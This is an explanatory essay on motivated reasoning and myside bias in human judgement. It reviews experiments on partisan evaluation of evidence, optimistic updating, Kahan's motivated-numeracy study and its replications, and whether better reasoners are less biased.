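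A commenter on the reply argues that if Haley expects to value a bet on tails at only 48 cents after the search, she should be willing to sell it for 49 cents now. Someone could then buy it along with a 50-cent bet on heads, paying 99 cents for a certain dollar. Haley can refuse to sell, because a bet on tails pays out half of the time, whatever she later thinks it is worth. But by refusing she admits that she expects to be too confident of heads on average. Dorst can accept this, since in his model each search still brings her closer to the truth.

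The model has that property because Dorst assumes that people who miss a word still pick up a faint clue that always points the right way. This is plausible for word puzzles, since people have read many thousands of words and can sense what looks like one. It is much less plausible that someone who fails to find a flaw in a study of gun control has a reliable hunch about whether it contains one. Dorst says he has shown only that real polarisation might be rational, not that it is.

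### Why the same data fit wishes and prior beliefs

The experiments seldom measure what participants assume, so researchers often cannot tell whether a wish or a prior belief produced a result. Explanations that predict the same data in a given experiment are called observationally equivalent. Jern and colleagues trace the idea that prior beliefs can justify uneven ratings to earlier work, including a 1993 paper by Koehler on how scientists judge the quality of evidence.

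Druckman and McGrath (2019) review research on climate opinion in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*. They conclude that the evidence fits motivated reasoning no better than it fits people who want accurate beliefs "but vary in what they consider to be credible evidence". Suppose two people read a scientific report on global warming and an article calling it a hoax, and both accept only the article. One rejects the report because he dislikes its conclusion, the other because she distrusts scientists in general and trusts the newspaper that printed the article. Both end up with the same opinion and would give the same answers in a survey.

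The problem also affects research on what people choose to read and how opinions change over time. In one study, people who were certain about global warming later used conservative media less. They may have been looking for agreement, or for sources they thought reliable. In another, support for action on climate change rose among American Democrats and fell among Republicans between 2010 and 2014. Druckman and McGrath point out that the two groups were hearing different things from politicians they trusted. Even someone whose opinion moves away from a message may be trying to be accurate. For example, a voter who overhears advice meant for people with opposing interests may reasonably do the reverse.

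Randomly assigning people to read congenial or uncongenial results does not separate motivated reasoning from sensible updating. A result that suits someone's politics usually also fits what they already believe, so the experimenter changes both at once. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand raised this difficulty in 2020. Motivated reasoning and sensible updating can even produce identical answers. Suppose a man wants a claim to be true, and this leads him to double the odds he gives it whenever he states his opinion. A woman with no such wish, who started with odds twice as high as his, will give the same answer after any evidence they both see. The political scientist Andrew Little discussed this kind of equivalence in 2025.

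The difference still matters for persuading people. Someone who distrusts scientists might accept the same facts from a source they find credible, such as a religious leader. For someone who rejects the facts because the conclusion is unwelcome, a more credible source may not help, and a communicator would have to change what the person wants or make the conclusion less threatening.

Aileen Oeberst and Roland Imhoff extended the case for prior beliefs in 2023. They proposed that many biases that psychologists study separately come from a few basic beliefs, such as "my assessments are correct", together with a general tendency to process information in line with one's beliefs. Someone who is sure of seeing the world accurately will tend to find a balanced news report slanted, because it gives space to claims they think are false. They will also tend to think that people who disagree with them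 are biased. None of this requires them to want a particular conclusion to be true. But such a wish could still explain why people believe their assessments are correct in the first place, and why they keep believing it after being wrong many times.

### The dispute over partisan bias

The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Jost made a similar objection to the meta-analysis by Ditto and colleagues, which found about equal bias among American liberals and conservatives. They argued that it is "perfectly rational to evaluate new information on the basis of prior beliefs". Without a standard for the correct rating of each study, an experiment can show that two groups rated a study differently, but not that either group was wrong.

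Ditto, Clark and colleagues reply in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* that Bayes' rule specifies how to combine evidence with a prior belief but not how to judge the evidence itself. Someone who judged studies only by whether the results matched their beliefs would never learn from a good study with an unwelcome result. For this reason, their meta-analysis relied on people's judgements of specific information they had seen, such as the quality of a study. The researchers think these judgements are harder to explain as rational updating than general opinions are.

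The homework example suggests otherwise. The evidence has the same strength for both neighbours, since the result against homework is about three and a half times as likely if homework does not help, whatever each believed beforehand. Yet they should disagree about whether the study was sound. Quality ratings are therefore one of the measures on which unbiased people should disagree. Ditto and colleagues are right that the weight a person gives to evidence should not depend on whether they like the conclusion it supports, but a quality rating does not measure that weight directly.

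They also asked 401 Americans whether various patterns of judgement showed bias, including rating a study's methods more favourably when it supports one's politics. Over 90% said each pattern did, and 98% said so of the example about studies. This shows that the researchers use the word "bias" as most people do, but not that most people have considered whether the pattern could be reasonable.

Ditto and colleagues' best evidence comes from judgements that prior beliefs should hardly affect. In one experiment, people accepted an unclear mark on a ballot as a valid vote when it favoured their own candidate and rejected the same mark when it favoured the opponent. In another, people thought the same dirty campaign trick was worse when the other party used it. A reasonable expectation that one's own candidate will get more votes, or that the other party cheats more often, does not justify applying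 a different rule to the same mark or thinking the same trick worse. Ditto and colleagues concede that prior beliefs are a better justification in other experiments, such as those in which people judge an unfamiliar policy by which party supports it.

Baron and Jost also wanted researchers to compare the accuracy of liberal and conservative beliefs. Ditto and colleagues answer that accuracy and bias are different. A liberal who accepts any argument for climate change, however weak, is biased toward a true belief. Two unbiased people can hold different beliefs, one of them false, because they have heard different things.

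### Where the Bayesian defence fails

Bayesian updating can justify rating opposing studies more harshly, but it doesn't justify everything people do with those ratings. Suppose the woman in the homework example reads one study on each side and rates the one that agrees with her sound at 0.78 and the other at 0.55, as she should. She then decides how much each study should change her mind as if she had reached those ratings independently of her prior belief. Her belief rises from 0.80 to about 0.87, when it should have stayed at 0.80. Her neighbour makes the same mistake and falls from 0.20 to about 0.13. Each has counted their prior belief twice, once to mark down the opposing study and again as the starting point for the update. If she ignores the opposing study, her belief will rise to 0.93.

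Lord and colleagues thought this was their students' mistake. Jern and colleagues reply that a correct calculation can look much the same. In their example, a doctor discounts one test because of a prior belief and ends up holding that belief more strongly. The doctor makes no mistake, because the calculation uses the prior belief once and still allows some chance that the discounted test was right. An observer could distinguish the doctor from someone who ignored the test only by how much the belief changed, and researchers can judge that only if they know what each person believed beforehand.

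Some patterns of updating are irrational whatever a person believed beforehand. Jern and colleagues give the example of a gambler who, after every spin, becomes more convinced that a roulette wheel favours red, whether the ball lands on red, black or green. No prior belief can justify this, because if red is evidence for the gambler's theory, at least one other result must be evidence against it. The same applies to a partisan who takes a rise in unemployment as proof that the government is failing, and would have taken a fall as proof that it was faking the figures.

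## Experiments that separate wishes from prior beliefs

A supporter of the death penalty may praise a study that found it effective because she wants that to be true or because she already believes it. Researchers have designed several experiments to separate these two explanations, and each has a different limitation.

### Rating a study before knowing its result

People who do not know a study's result cannot mark the study down for it. Celniker and Ditto (2024) used this in four experiments with 4,010 people in total, reported in *Of preferences and priors*. *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022) describes the experiments in more detail.

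In the first experiment, people rated on seven-point scales how far they supported capital punishment, which measured what they wanted, and how well they thought it deterred violent crime, which measured what they believed. Everyone then read how researchers had compared murder rates in ten pairs of neighbouring states that differed in whether they had the death penalty. Half of the participants rated the study's methods before seeing its result. The other half first read the result, which was always that the death penalty worked, because murder rates were lower with it in eight of the ten pairs. Participants rated specific points, such as whether ten pairs were enough and whether a state's murder rate is a good measure of its violent crime.

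Some people rated the study without knowing its result. Their ratings can show whether opponents of the death penalty simply dislike comparisons between states, whatever those comparisons find. In this group, neither support for the death penalty nor belief in its effect had any detectable relation to the ratings. Among people who knew the result, each extra point of support went with a rating about a quarter of a point higher.

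A larger experiment with the same materials and 912 people in the analysis showed the same pattern. The table shows its estimates for people whose belief in deterrence was well below average, average, or well above average.

| Belief that capital punishment deters crime | Rating of methods by people who did not know the result (out of 7) | Rating by people who knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Below average | 5.22 | 4.11 |
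| Average | 5.20 | 4.71 |
| Above average | 5.19 | 5.32 |

Nearly all of the difference came from people marking down a result they disliked, while those who welcomed it hardly raised their ratings. Blind rating also affected later beliefs. Doubters who had rated the methods first moved about a quarter of a point further toward the study's conclusion than doubters who had not.

In this experiment, support and belief each predicted the ratings even when Celniker held the other constant. But most of their influence overlapped, since people who support the death penalty usually think it works (the correlation was 0.76). In the first of the smaller experiments, only belief had a clear separate effect. In another, 463 people judged a study of trigger warnings, which tell readers that a text may distress them. Only support had a separate effect there, and the whole pattern was much weaker.

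The homework example shows that prior beliefs can affect how someone who just wants the truth judges methods, though Celniker argues otherwise. It also shows that lopsided ratings don't prove a wish, since the woman loses more trust in a study that surprises her than she gains in one that agrees with her. Celniker's specific questions make it harder to explain the ratings by prior beliefs alone, because whether ten pairs of states are enough doesn't depend on what they show. But the score also included a question about how valid the results were, and people's answers on different aspects of the study were so similar that they may have been reporting one overall impression.

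The separate effect of support is better evidence of a wish, because liking the death penalty is no reason to doubt a sample size. But one seven-point question measures belief crudely. If two people both choose 3 and only one supports the death penalty, the supporter probably believes in it a little more. The effect of support may then come from a difference in belief that the question missed. Support and belief are easier to separate on some topics. *Reasoning about climate change* reports correlations of only 0.34 and 0.44 between Americans' party and their beliefs about the climate, and most supporters of both parties in its samples accepted that humans cause climate change.

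Measuring wishes and beliefs separately can also hide some of the influence of wishes, since, as Hutmacher and colleagues point out, a person may believe something because they want it to be true. If a man decided twenty years ago that the death penalty deters murder because he liked the idea, his wish will be recorded as a belief when he answers Celniker's questions.

### Messages that carry no information

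In *The Fake News Effect*, the economist Michael Thaler (2020) designed messages whose truth people could not judge from their prior beliefs. One question, about crime under President Obama, gave the American murder rate in 2008 (54 per million people) and asked for the rate in 2016. Participants gave the number that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. A message then told them that the answer was greater, or less, than their guess. It came from one of two sources chosen at random, "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. Participants did not know which, and were asked how likely it was that the message came from True News.

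Suppose a woman guesses 50 and then reads that the answer is greater than 50. True News sends that message if the rate is above 50, and Fake News sends it if the rate is below 50. She thinks each case has a probability of one half, so both sources are equally likely to send the message, and it should not change her belief about which one did. The same holds for someone convinced that crime soared under Obama, because they will have made a higher guess and the message will be about that guess. Even people who cling too hard to their prior beliefs, or react too little to evidence in general, should trust "greater than" and "less than" messages equally.

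Thaler ran the experiment online in June 2018. The main analysis covers 897 Americans who preferred one party to the other, and nine political topics, including climate change, gun laws and refugees. On average, people thought a message was 9 percentage points more likely to be true when it suited their party. The gap appeared on eight of the nine topics and was larger for stronger partisans. Trust in messages about neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, was in between, so people seem to have both overtrusted welcome messages and undertrusted unwelcome ones. They also overtrusted messages saying they had done well in the experiment.

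This cost them money, because each answer earned points toward a bonus. Participants averaged about 66 points, while someone who ignored the messages and always answered "5 out of 10" would have averaged 75.

They also trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News on the political questions, but not on the neutral ones. Thaler's explanation is that wishes had already distorted their guesses. If a Republican's guess for the murder rate is too high, a message that the true figure is higher still can come only from Fake News, and the Republican would like to believe it. This is indirect evidence that wishes shaped beliefs before the experiment. The 9-point gap doesn't include this earlier effect, because Thaler compared each message with what the person believed at the time, however they had formed that belief.

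Half of the participants could guess again after seeing the message. They followed it more often when it suited their party, but this difference disappeared once Thaler controlled for how much they trusted it. Their wishes seem to have influenced the second guess by affecting whether they believed the message.

A replication a year later, with 982 partisans, found a gap of 7.1 points on questions with the original wording and 3.5 on new or reworded ones. Three of the original topics, including crime under Obama, no longer showed a clear effect. The bias therefore looks real but smaller than first estimated.

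The design depends on people accurately reporting the median of their beliefs, and a small error would be enough to produce the result. If people thought there was a 54.5% chance that the truth lay on their party's side of their guess, they should give a message favoring their party a 54.5% chance of being true and an opposing message 45.5%, which is a gap of 9 points without any bias. The errors would have to lean away from people's own party, which could happen if people guess cautiously at first and move toward their party's view when the second screen makes them think again. Thaler found that people spent the same time on welcome and unwelcome messages, about 15 seconds. That does not rule this out, because people who thought again for equally long after either message would still move toward their party's view. Other explanations fit less well. People who wanted to express loyalty to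 their party, for instance, would already have done so in their first guess and would have had no reason to move further afterwards.

A message that says only "greater than" also differs from real news, which gives reasons and comes from an outlet whose record people know. Kunda's theory predicts that wishes can influence beliefs most when there is little evidence, and these messages provide very little. Thaler therefore expects precise evidence to bring partisans closer together. The experiment shows that people's politics can affect what they trust when they have nothing else to go on, but not how much politics matters when they have other information.

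### Good news and bad news

Economists have also run many experiments with informative messages whose reliability participants know. Suppose a woman thinks there is an even chance that she scored in the top half on an intelligence test, and then gets a report that is right three times in four. By Bayes' rule, her belief should rise to 75% if the report says she is in the top half and fall to 25% if it says she is not. If she moves to 70% after good news and only to 40% after bad news, she has reacted too little to both, but less to the bad news. Because the experimenters know her starting belief and the report's reliability, they can calculate what an unbiased person would have concluded.

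Two of the best-known experiments found that people learned more from good news than from bad. David Eil and Justin Rao (2011) gave people information about their own intelligence or looks, and Markus Möbius and colleagues (2022) gave people information about their intelligence. But Thaler lists five other experiments that did not find the effect, and Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, notes that people in some experiments react more to bad news. People in experiments of this kind usually change their beliefs far too little whatever the news, which makes a modest difference between good and bad news hard to detect.

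Some of the conflicting results may reflect differences in the experiments. Qiao describes work by Christoph Drobner in which people updated their beliefs optimistically when they did not expect to learn the truth soon, but evenly when they expected to learn it immediately. This fits Bénabou and Tirole's account of beliefs as valued goods, since a flattering belief is worth little if it will soon be disproved. The evidence is less clear on whether ambiguous information increases the bias, as Kunda's theory predicts. Engelmann and colleagues (2024) found that wishful thinking grew as evidence became more ambiguous, but Hu and Papadokonstantaki (2025) found the strongest asymmetry when people knew exactly how accurate their feedback was, and none when its accuracy was ambiguous.

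These experiments handle prior beliefs well if participants state their beliefs honestly and accept what the experimenter says about the accuracy of the report they receive. The second condition is doubtful, because someone who has always done well in exams may privately decide that an unflattering report is less reliable than the instructions say. The experiments also don't show how participants formed their starting beliefs. Someone who has spent years excusing poor marks starts with a flattering belief, and the calculation takes it as given.

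### The dispute over optimistic updating

Psychologists have argued for more than a decade about a similar finding. In 2011 the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people how likely they were to suffer various misfortunes, such as serious illness, then told them how common each one was and asked again. People changed their estimates more when the average risk was lower than their own estimate than when it was higher. Sharot and colleagues concluded that people take in good news more readily than bad, which would explain why they stay optimistic despite the evidence.

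Critics, among them Adam Harris and Punit Shah, replied that the pattern is a statistical artefact, which the task's design and scoring could produce without any optimism. One problem is deciding what counts as good news. Suppose a smoker puts her own risk of a disease at 20%, because she thinks the average risk is 10% and that smoking doubles it. She then learns that the average is 15%. The original scoring treats this as good news because 15 is less than 20, but for her it is bad news, and she should raise her estimate to 30%. Another problem is that most of the misfortunes were uncommon, so estimates had more room to be too high than too low, and errors of the same size in opposite directions did not call for equal corrections.

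In 2016 Shah and colleagues showed that simulated people who followed Bayes' rule exactly could appear optimistic on this task. They applied several alternative analyses to five experiments and found no optimistic updating, though they acknowledged that each analysis had weaknesses. In 2017 Neil Garrett and Sharot corrected what they regarded as flaws in the critics' experiments and also applied the critics' methods to their own earlier data. The bias remained in both. In 2022 Burton and colleagues reported the same lopsided updating for life events that are neither good nor bad.

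Burton's result is the most damaging to the method, because people have no wishes about neutral events, so the task can produce the asymmetry on its own. Wishes may still add to the asymmetry when the event is a serious illness, but a task that produces a bias without a motive cannot measure how much of the bias elsewhere is due to motive. Hutmacher and colleagues consider the dispute unsettled. They also describe a proposal by Sommer and colleagues (2024) that wishes can affect how people choose and interpret information, but not how they then update their beliefs. Thaler's second guesses fit this proposal, since party made no further difference once people had decided how far to trust a message.

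### Paying people to want something

Most people already have a view of their own health or intelligence, and a long-held wish may have shaped that view. Economists can avoid this problem by creating a new wish. They pay participants more if one of two things turns out to be true, such as a computer having picked one urn rather than another, and tell them the odds at the start. Participants had no wish about the urn before the experiment, so an old wish can't have shaped their prior belief.

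The results are again mixed. In an early experiment of this kind, Guy Mayraz randomly assigned people's stakes and found that their beliefs shifted toward the outcome that paid them more, and shifted further when they were more uncertain. Kai Barron later found that people updated about as Bayes' rule requires, with no clear difference between good and bad news.

Unlike most of these experiments, Qiao's own, reported in September 2026, used evidence that could support opposite conclusions depending on how one thought it came about, as real evidence often can. A computer picked one of two urns, X or Y, and separately picked one of two carts, A or B. Each cart had its own X and Y, with its own mix of purple and orange balls. Participants saw the colour of one ball from the chosen urn, without knowing which cart it came from, and said how likely it was that the urn was X.

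Suppose that purple balls make up 80% of urn X and 30% of urn Y in cart A, but 40% of urn X and 75% of urn Y in cart B, and that X and Y are equally likely at the start. A purple ball is evidence for X if it came from cart A, and for Y if it came from cart B. Someone who gives both carts equal weight should put the chance of X at 53%. Someone who assumes the ball came from whichever cart was more likely to produce it will choose B, where the chance of drawing purple is 57.5% rather than 55%, and put the chance of X at 35%. If that person hopes for X, a slight distortion in how they see the carts could make them choose A instead, and their answer would jump to 73%. The same distortion would hardly change the answer of someone who weighs both carts.

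Participants did the task in two blocks. One paid them the same whichever urn the computer picked, and the other paid them more if it picked X. Qiao used only the equal-pay block to work out how each person reasoned. More than 60% averaged across the carts, around 17% chose the cart that fitted best, and Qiao classified the rest as non-movers. Higher pay for X raised the reported chance of X by 8.4 percentage points among those who chose the best-fitting cart, by 0.5 among those who averaged, and by 1.7 overall. An effect concentrated in a sixth of the participants would be easy to miss in an average, which may be one reason earlier experiments disagree.

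It is less certain whether people really jump from one cart to the other. If they do, the pay should matter most when the two carts fit the ball almost equally well. The results leaned that way, but the pattern could be due to chance. The estimated size of the group also depends on the statistical method. It grew to about a third of participants when Qiao's model allowed some types of people to answer more erratically than others.

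Controlling beliefs in this way makes these experiments less like everyday reasoning. Wanting to win a few dollars is a much weaker wish than wanting one's religion or party to be right, and participants don't have friends who share it. They also know the exact contents of both carts. A voter weighing two explanations for a rise in unemployment has no such list and could find many more ways to reach the preferred answer.

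### Assigning people to a team

Tyler Hubeny and colleagues used random assignment to create a group loyalty, which is closer to politics than a payment is. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, they wanted to test the idea that partisans disagree only because they have heard different things. Real Democrats and Republicans follow different news, so the researchers gave more than 600 Americans a sham personality test and told them it placed them in Team Spain, Team Greece or neither. The assignment was random, so the teams should have been equally well informed about the two countries.

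Participants then judged whether statements were true. Some flattered Spain, such as the statement that it has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece, and others flattered Greece. The researchers analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which distinguishes between how well people tell true statements from false ones and how readily they accept any statement as true. Participants accepted statements favouring their own team more readily and those favouring the other team less readily.

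Differences in knowledge cannot explain this result, and no comparison of real partisans can rule them out as firmly. The evidence that a wish caused it is weaker. People who think well of themselves and have just learned from a personality test that they belong with Spain might infer that Spain is probably impressive too. This fits Oeberst and Imhoff's account, which requires only a general belief that one's own group is good. Some participants may also have been playing along, calling a statement true without much believing it.

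The statements were also mostly about things people know little about. Few Americans could say how many Nobel laureates either country has, so a slight preference could decide the answer. A Democrat judging a claim about the economy usually knows more than that, and gets further reasons from party leaders and friends. This could make the bias larger or smaller than it was for Team Spain. The experiment shows that loyalty can shift what people accept without any difference in knowledge, but it doesn't show how much of the real gap between the parties loyalty explains. Lifelong partisans have also had decades in which their loyalties could influence what they read and whom they trusted, so earlier wishes may have produced some of the difference in knowledge that Hubeny's team removed.

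## Whether better reasoners are less biased

Explanations of myside bias differ on who should show it most. If people are biased because they think too little, those who reason well and check their first answers should be less biased. The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand took this view in their 2019 article "Lazy, not biased", which found that people who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test were better at telling false news headlines from true ones, even when the headlines suited their politics.

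If people use reasoning to defend the conclusions they want, better reasoners should be more biased, because they can find flaws in unwelcome evidence that others would miss. Kahan predicts this for politically divisive questions in his theory of identity-protective cognition. In experiments, however, the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West have mostly found that intelligence makes little difference to myside bias.

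*Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (Kahan, 2013) argued that people need little skill to fit in with their group, since they can pick up its opinions from friends and politicians, but that skilled reasoners can also follow complicated evidence, see what it implies for their side and think of a reply. In a study of 1,750 Americans, those who scored highest on the Cognitive Reflection Test were the most likely to judge evidence in line with their politics. Liberals and conservatives did equally well on the test.

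One of the three questions on the Cognitive Reflection Test asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The answer is 5 cents, which only 13% of Kahan's participants got right. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The average score on the test was 0.65 out of three, so relatively few people scored high enough to show what very reflective people do.

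### The skin cream and the gun ban

Kahan's best-known evidence comes from an experiment that presented the same numbers as either medical or political data. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested the numeracy (skill with numbers) of 1,111 American adults, who answered an average of 3.7 out of nine questions correctly. Some then read about a trial of a new skin cream and saw a table of results. Yu and Opfer (2024) give the numbers in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*. The last column here shows the calculation participants had to do themselves.

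| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who didn't. Most people answer problems like this with a shortcut. They notice that 223 is more than 75, so most people who used the cream got better, or that 223 is more than 107, so more people got better with the cream than without it. Both shortcuts suggest that the cream works, but people who used it were less likely to get better than people who didn't. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. Some participants saw the table with the column headings swapped, which reversed the correct answer.

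Other participants saw the same four numbers in a table about cities. The rows compared cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not, and the columns gave the number of cities where crime had fallen and where it had risen. Again there were two versions, one in which bans were associated with less crime and one in which they were associated with more.

Overall, 59% of participants got the problem wrong. In the skin cream version, more numerate people did better whatever their politics, although only 75% of the most numerate tenth found the right answer. In the gun version, numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited a person's politics. The next table compares people who scored seven on the numeracy test with people who scored three. It gives estimates, from the researchers' statistical model, of how many percentage points more likely the higher scorers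 were to read the gun figures correctly.

| | Figures suited their politics | Figures went against their politics |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 | 11 |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 | 3 |

Politics affected people's answers more if they were numerate. People with low numeracy scores were 25 percentage points more likely to read the figures correctly when the correct answer suited their politics than when it did not. Among people with high scores, the gap was 45 points.

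Suppose a numerate supporter of gun control sees the version of the table in which crime rose in 223 of the cities with bans and fell in only 75. At first glance, the bans seem to have failed. She doesn't like this, so she compares the proportions and finds that crime rose in an even larger share of the cities without bans. A numerate opponent of gun control looks at the same table, gets the answer he hoped for and stops. Kahan and colleagues call this motivated numeracy. They think it helps each person fit in with their group but is disastrous for a democracy if everyone does it. If they are right, better teaching of maths and science will not end political disputes about facts.

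The supporter could behave this way without wanting a particular answer. If she sincerely believes that bans work, her first impression of the figures will surprise her, and people have good reason to double-check a surprising result. But participants only had to say what the figures showed, which has a correct answer regardless of what anyone believed beforehand, unlike the quality of a study, on which two unbiased people can disagree. Prior beliefs could explain why people failed to check a wrong answer, but not justify the answer itself.

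Kahan and colleagues also found, without having predicted it, that participants with average politics and numeracy were about 26 points more likely to get the answer right when the figures showed bans going with more crime than when they showed bans going with less. They suggest that many people in both parties expected a ban not to work, so an expectation that had little to do with party may also have affected the answers. The 20-point difference between the two gaps, the estimate that matters most to their theory, is also imprecise. Its margin of error is 16 points, so the difference could be as small as 4 points or as large as 36.

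### Attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers soon had trouble finding the effect. In 2017 Ballarini and Sloman reported that they had failed to replicate it while testing a way of reducing bias. A guest post on Kahan's website (Cultural Cognition Project, 2017) disputed whether their study was a fair test. Kahan and Ellen Peters argued that a proper test needed a large, representative sample of Americans, and that many replications had used small samples of people who were easy to recruit.

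*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists ten earlier attempts by other teams to find out whether numeracy makes politically motivated reasoning worse. One, in Australia, found that it does, six did not find this, and three had mixed results. The mixed group includes a 2021 study in Sweden by Emil Persson and colleagues, who preregistered it by publishing their plan in advance. But Persson's own group, in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022), writes that the study failed to find evidence that numeracy makes the bias worse.

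Stagnaro and colleagues then ran the kind of test that Kahan had asked for. They used a panel drawn at random from American households, and one of the original authors agreed beforehand that it was representative enough. The 2,355 participants, about twice as many as in the original study, each saw the table with Kahan's numbers on one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

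People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate people were more accurate overall, but the bias was about the same size at every level of numeracy. On gun control, the original topic, less numerate people appeared more biased, with a gap of about 19 points among those with below-average scores and 2 points among the rest. Each topic had only about a fifth of the participants, though, so chance could explain that difference.

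One of the researchers was Rand, whose own theory predicts that reasoning helps, but the sample and the published plan left them little room to steer the result. The result doesn't clearly support his theory either. If people were biased only because they were lazy, the bias should have been smaller among more numerate people, and it was not. When the researchers controlled for whether the answer fitted what people already believed about the topic, politics still made a difference of about 8 points, and prior beliefs made a separate difference of about 6.

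Some studies suggest that prior beliefs matter more than party. Yu and Opfer gave 1,000 American adults the skin cream or gun problem in 2021. Numeracy strengthened the effect of the beliefs people had stated beforehand about whether gun control reduces crime, but not the effect of their political identity. This supports the idea that numerate people check the answers that surprise them. But Stagnaro and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their larger, more representative sample and did not find it.

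Maguire and colleagues found no political bias. In October 2020, just before the presidential election, they gave 1,500 Americans tables of data about face masks, lockdowns, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on every table, whichever conclusion the figures supported. Participants did rely on their existing beliefs, though. Another table, with no political content, compared how often COVID-19 patients and flu patients had a dry cough. Of the people who saw it, 86% said the cough was more common in COVID-19 patients, although half of the dry cough tables showed the reverse.

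A study of climate opinion, *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, suggests that results may differ partly because researchers measure bias in different ways. Its first measure was how unevenly people treated two invented studies, regardless of which one they favoured, and more numerate people were more even-handed. Its second was how closely people's judgements followed their own attitudes, and the data were too weak to show whether numeracy made any difference.

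Yu and Opfer also tried presenting the figures as two lines of equal length, each divided in proportion to how many cities had more crime and how many had less. Accuracy was 75% higher than with the table, and the lines helped as much when the figures contradicted people's politics as when they supported them. Many of the mistakes in these experiments seem to happen because everyone finds proportions hard to compare.

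### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Kahan's explanation requires that people who reach the answer they want do so by calculating. McKenna and Dunning (2024), in *Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence*, tested this by asking 2,799 people across three studies to interpret figures from studies of gun control. As before, people reached the correct conclusion more often when it suited their politics. This bias was unrelated to numeracy or to how hard people thought, although both made people more accurate overall.

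McKenna and Dunning also looked at the reasons people gave. People reached the correct conclusion more often when it was welcome, but they were not more likely to have a valid statistical reason for it. In the earlier table, crime rose in 223 cities with bans and fell in 75, and rose in 107 cities without bans and fell in 21. A supporter of gun control might say that bans work because crime fell in 75 cities with bans and only 21 without. That conclusion is correct, but the reason is invalid because the table includes far more cities with bans.

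Finding a bad reason for an answer one likes takes no skill, which would explain why numeracy makes no difference to the bias. McKenna and Dunning call this kind of reasoning "expressive rationalization", and it resembles Haidt's account of people who look for a justification and stop at the first one that fits.

McKenna and Dunning found in their second study that having to guess did not explain the pattern. In the third, the reasons people gave, good and bad, had some influence on how they later judged other sets of figures. People who were only stating their side's position, without believing that the figures supported it, would have had no reason to stick to a method. Statistical training did not reduce the bias.

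### Reflection and political news

In *Mind over bias*, Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026) asked 504 people in the United Kingdom to judge news messages on political and other topics, which gave 4,963 ratings. People more often meet political evidence in messages like these than in tables of figures. On several topics, participants favoured messages that suited them. The researchers also measured cognitive reflection and inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response.

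A study of 504 people found that neither reflectiveness nor inhibitory control had more than a small relation to myside bias. On political topics, the data favored the hypothesis that reflective people are less biased over Kahan's prediction that they are more biased. The results for inhibitory control were inconclusive. The study had too few people to measure a small relation precisely, so it is better evidence against a large effect in either direction than for a small reduction in bias.

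Surveys of opinion still seem to support Kahan. *Pro-Science Beliefs*, a paper on analytic thinking, reports that the most reflective American liberals worry more about climate change than other liberals, while the most reflective conservatives worry less than other conservatives. Reflective liberals and conservatives also differ more than less reflective ones on stem cell research, the big bang and evolution. Pennycook and colleagues doubt that motivated reasoning is directly responsible. Reflective people may, for example, follow politics more closely and so know better what their own side's experts and politicians say. In that case they would disagree more even if they judged the evidence fairly.

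Cognitive ability and cognitive reflection may also have different effects. *Cognitive ability, but not cognitive reflection, predicts expressing greater political animosity* (Cassario, Vallabha and colleagues, 2024) analysed two national surveys with 9,035 Americans. People with higher cognitive ability expressed more hostility toward groups on the other side of politics and more favour toward groups on their own, most clearly among liberals. Cognitive reflection did not predict hostility in the same way. Disliking opponents is different from misreading evidence, but people's feelings about the other side probably affect which of its arguments they take seriously.

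### Intelligence without a warning

In the 1980s David Perkins found that more intelligent people gave more arguments on a disputed question, but intelligence had much less to do with how many arguments they gave against their own position. Mercier and Sperber would expect this, since their theory implies that better reasoners are mostly better at arguing for their own side. Stanovich and Maggie Toplak later asked people to write arguments for and against proposals such as making students pay the full cost of their university education. Most gave more arguments for their own side, and people with higher cognitive ability favored their side as much as the others did.

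In an experiment that Stanovich and West published in 2008, people with above-average intelligence for the sample were as biased as the rest. One group read that a particular German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the people in another car in a crash, and that the US government was considering a ban. In this group, 78.4% said that the United States should ban the car, and 73.7% said that it should not be allowed on American streets like other cars. The other group read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, the American car it actually described, and read that Germany was considering a ban. Only 51.4% thought that Germany should ban it, and 39.2% thought that it should not be allowed on German streets.

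Familiarity with the car, rather than loyalty, may explain some of the difference, because the first group read about an unnamed car and the second about one they knew. Someone whose neighbour has driven an Explorer for years without a fatal accident may doubt the figure. But this would not explain why intelligence made no difference, unless more and less intelligent people had the same experience of the car and gave it the same weight.

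Stanovich and West also compared groups of students on 15 questions where people's own circumstances might affect their beliefs. Smokers were less likely than others to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful, and people who had voted for George W. Bush were more likely to think that invading Iraq had made Americans safer. The difference between groups was not smaller among the more able students on any of the 15 questions. All the students had got into university, so the studies may have missed an effect that would appear across a wider range of ability.

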